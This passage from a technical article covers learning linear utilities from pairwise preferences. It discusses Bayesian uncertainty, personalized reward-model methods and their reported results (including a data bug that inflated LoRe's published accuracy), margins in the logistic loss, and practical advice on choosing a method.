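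The spread of the distribution around its peak measures how much we have learned. For the three flats with C = 1, the peak is (0.40, 0.40), where A has a utility 0.40 higher than B. A large, noisy flat (3, 0) has the same advantage over a small, quiet one (0, 2). Under a normal approximation to the distribution, the standard deviation of the utility gap is 1.4 for A and B and 2.1 for the new pair. We therefore know less about the new pair, but we can't see this from the single best weight vector. Nor can we use that vector to distinguish a person who is nearly indifferent from one whose tastes we haven't learned.

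The cost is computation. The product above is not a standard distribution, so we have to approximate it. One way is to draw thousands of weight vectors from it, and each draw requires going through the whole archive. The normal approximation is cheaper and needs only the matrix

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + I/C,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of answer i and I is the identity matrix. The inverse of H describes the spread. With n comparisons and m features, building H takes on the order of nm² operations and inverting it takes m³. That is instant for 20 features, but for the 4,096 features of a typical language model it comes to about 69 billion operations after every answer. Choosing the next question can cost more than the fit, and the Bayesian methods that Teso and colleagues compared with SETMARGIN had to list every option.

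The matrix H also helps choose questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) ask about the pair whose utility gap is most uncertain, which is the one with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d. With about 15 questions chosen this way, their method predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random ones. They keep a region that contains the true weights with high probability, rather than a full Bayesian distribution. The tightest known region requires a different H for every candidate weight vector, which is too slow, so they compute H only at the current estimate. This approximation makes the guarantee weaken exponentially as features are added, although the rule worked well in practice.

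Schacht and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the inverse of a matrix like H. Questions that make H larger therefore also lower this bound, which justifies planning the questions in advance.

### Linear utilities in language models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. In the standard design, a language model takes the prompt and response as input and produces a long list of numbers, called features, at the last word or symbol. A linear layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of these features. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes training such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss as the usual recipe. The reward is linear in the features, but training usually changes the features along with the weights, so the problem is no longer convex.

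Such a model gives everyone the same reward. Several recent methods instead give each user u a personal weight vector w_u on shared features, so that the utility of response x is w_u·φ(x). All but one of these methods learn the features from many people's comparisons, and all of them then hold the features fixed. For a new user, only the short weight vector remains to be fitted, which is ordinary logistic regression. The methods differ in how they obtain the features:

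- Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replace the single output of a reward model with several and train the whole network on comparisons labeled by rater. They call the result a reward-feature model.
- Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. Learning features and weights together is not convex, so the result depends on the starting point. They therefore start from a matrix factorization of the table of users and answers.
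- Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, compress the 4,096 features of an existing reward model into a small set of basis rewards. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so nobody can dislike what a basis reward measures.
- Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, have a language model read the questionnaire and name 20 features, such as how humorous a response is. A smaller model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. Because the features have names, users can see what affects their results.
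- Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Weights can be negative.

The table gives one main result for each method, measured on new options or new prompts. The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers.

| Method | Features | Answers per user | Users | Result | Baseline |
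|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | 32 | 10 | 500 simulated | About 70% | About 50% for language models shown the same answers |
| PReF | About 6 are enough | 10 | Simulated by a language model | 83% | 80% and 59% for two other personal methods |
| FaST, role-play | 20 | 64 | 10 simulated | 69.4% | 63.9% for a full reward model per user |
| FaST, explanations | 20 | 50 | 8 simulated | 75.3% | 72.0% for a full reward model per user |
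| LoRe | Small shared basis | About 4 | 643 real | 71.0% (faulty data, see below) | 61.0% for one reward for everyone |
| Reward basis decomposition | 1 to 20 tested | 50 | 60 real | 66.1% | 66.6% for the shared part alone |

(Shenfeld and colleagues label the PReF figures as win rates in their table, but their text describes them as a measure of how well the reward separates preferred from rejected responses. The feature count comes from a different data set.)

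The FaST results show why a short weight vector helps when answers are scarce. For explanations, a full reward model for each user predicted 99.6% of the training choices but only 72.0% of the new ones. A vector of 20 weights predicted 80.6% of the training choices and 75.3% of the new ones. Fitting the weights for all eight users took about 7 seconds on a CPU, compared with 50 minutes on a GPU for the full models. The accuracy advantage is less certain, because with a different language model it shrank to 1.3 percentage points for role-play and 0.1 for explanations.

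Barreto and colleagues found that the features have to come from data that distinguishes between people. When they took a reward model trained on pooled answers and fitted only its last layer to each user, it did no better than a single reward model used for everyone. They also proved a bound on how far the training error can be from the error for the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, part of the bound remains no matter how many comparisons each rater answers. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different randomly drawn rater.

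Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues gave each simulated user a taste for or against each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length, and added these up to score the response. A linear utility therefore fits these users by design, though the program still had to learn the features.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 comparisons, then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o response and a version adapted to the weights fitted to their answers. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but weaker evidence that the weights captured individual preferences. The volunteers did not see responses adapted to someone else's weights, and most of them might have liked those too.

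Eldagla and colleagues tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot responses, and found no benefit from personal weights. On Community Alignment, their full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model. Removing everyone's personal deviation changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the shared weights. For new users, fitting a deviation to five answers lowered the accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and even fitting it to 50 answers did not beat the shared weights.

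The same study corrects LoRe's results. The code that prepared the data stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response by its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the fault also affected the published accuracies, so the 10-point lead in the table is not reliable evidence.

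Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the method could have missed real personal differences by testing it on artificial users with different tastes. A user's own weights predicted about 40 percentage points more of these users' answers than another user's weights did, compared with roughly zero for the real people. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM features, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong differences with that amount of data, if the features express them.

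The null result may be due to the features, which Eldagla and colleagues took from a reward model that had learned one reward for everyone. Barreto and colleagues had already found such features unsuitable for adapting to individuals. Planting a preference in the features can't test whether they miss real differences between people. The null result is therefore strong evidence against this way of personalizing, but much weaker evidence that people's preferences hardly differ.

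### Margins in the logistic loss

Logistic regression can also include a required margin m:

log(1 + exp(m − w·d)).

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for such margins because the Bradley–Terry model is sensitive to noise and because a reward model should learn how much better one response is than another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta used them for its language model Llama 2. For example, if raters gave the preferred response a 5 and the other a 2, the margin could be 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements after scaling.

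Adding a margin makes the probabilities wrong. If a person picks A over B 70 times out of 100, the loss with m = 1 is lowest at a gap of 1.43. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a probability of 81% instead of 70%. Margins are therefore better suited to fits used only for ranking or for training another model.

Setting margins from ratings also brings back the difficulties people have with scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ratings with judgments of whether the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D. If it is, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A over B. The method holds that margin fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

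They applied this to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is than the original model to write it. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model judged which responses were better, but its judgments matched another language model's on only 69% of prompts.

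| Margin | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Wins against the model trained without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| 1 for every comparison | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Difference in ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Inferred, every preference equally represented | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred, random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |

A fixed margin of 1 barely changed the accuracy. Inferred margins improved either the accuracy or the responses, depending on how the researchers paired the preferences. With equal representation of weak and strong preferences, the model got more of the weak ones right but fewer of the strong ones, and its responses improved less. Random pairing puts strong preferences into the training data more often.

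Those answers about preference strength came from existing ratings. When a language model supplied them instead for a sample of 5,000 preferences, random pairing still won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for margins from ratings. Accuracy was almost the same as without a margin. No people answered the new kind of question, so we don't know how reliably they can answer it.

The support vector program for a linear utility can use such an answer directly. "A over B is a stronger preference than B over C" adds the linear constraint w·(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 1. For the three flats, adding this constraint changes the weights from (1, 1) to (5/3, 4/3), and the two utility gaps become 2 and 1.

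### Choosing a method

For one person and about forty mostly consistent answers, fitting the model takes a fraction of a second with either loss. If we need only a ranking or a recommendation, the support vector method is a good choice, because its multipliers show which answers to check. The features and the strength of the length penalty probably matter more than the choice of loss.

If the person has answered the same or similar questions several times and not always consistently, the logistic loss is better, because it uses the proportion of times they gave each answer. If we instead suspect that some answers were accidental mistakes, neither loss helps much, and it is safer to ask the person again about the answers that fit worst.

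If we need probabilities, we should use the logistic loss with a length penalty and no margin, and check the probabilities on held-out answers. For example, about 70% of the predictions made with about 70% confidence should be correct. Forty answers are too few for this check, so with a short archive we should treat the probabilities as rough. If there are at most a few dozen features, a Bayesian fit is worth the extra computation when we want to choose informative questions or when a wrong recommendation would have serious consequences.

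With either loss, we can impose hard constraints, such as non-negative weights or an answer that we know is correct. But the hinge loss keeps the program quadratic, so standard solvers can handle it. If we also have to design the options under rules, as in the computer shop, the hinge loss is much easier to combine with yes-or-no choices because it is piecewise linear.

When many people have each answered a few questions, we should share information between them. Hierarchical Bayes is a sensible first choice, since it predicted better than the support vector method in most of the commercial surveys. For text or images, where nobody can list the features by hand, a logistic fit on features from a neural network is the practical option. Before giving each user personal weights, we should check that those weights predict the user's new answers better than both the shared weights and another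 user's weights do.
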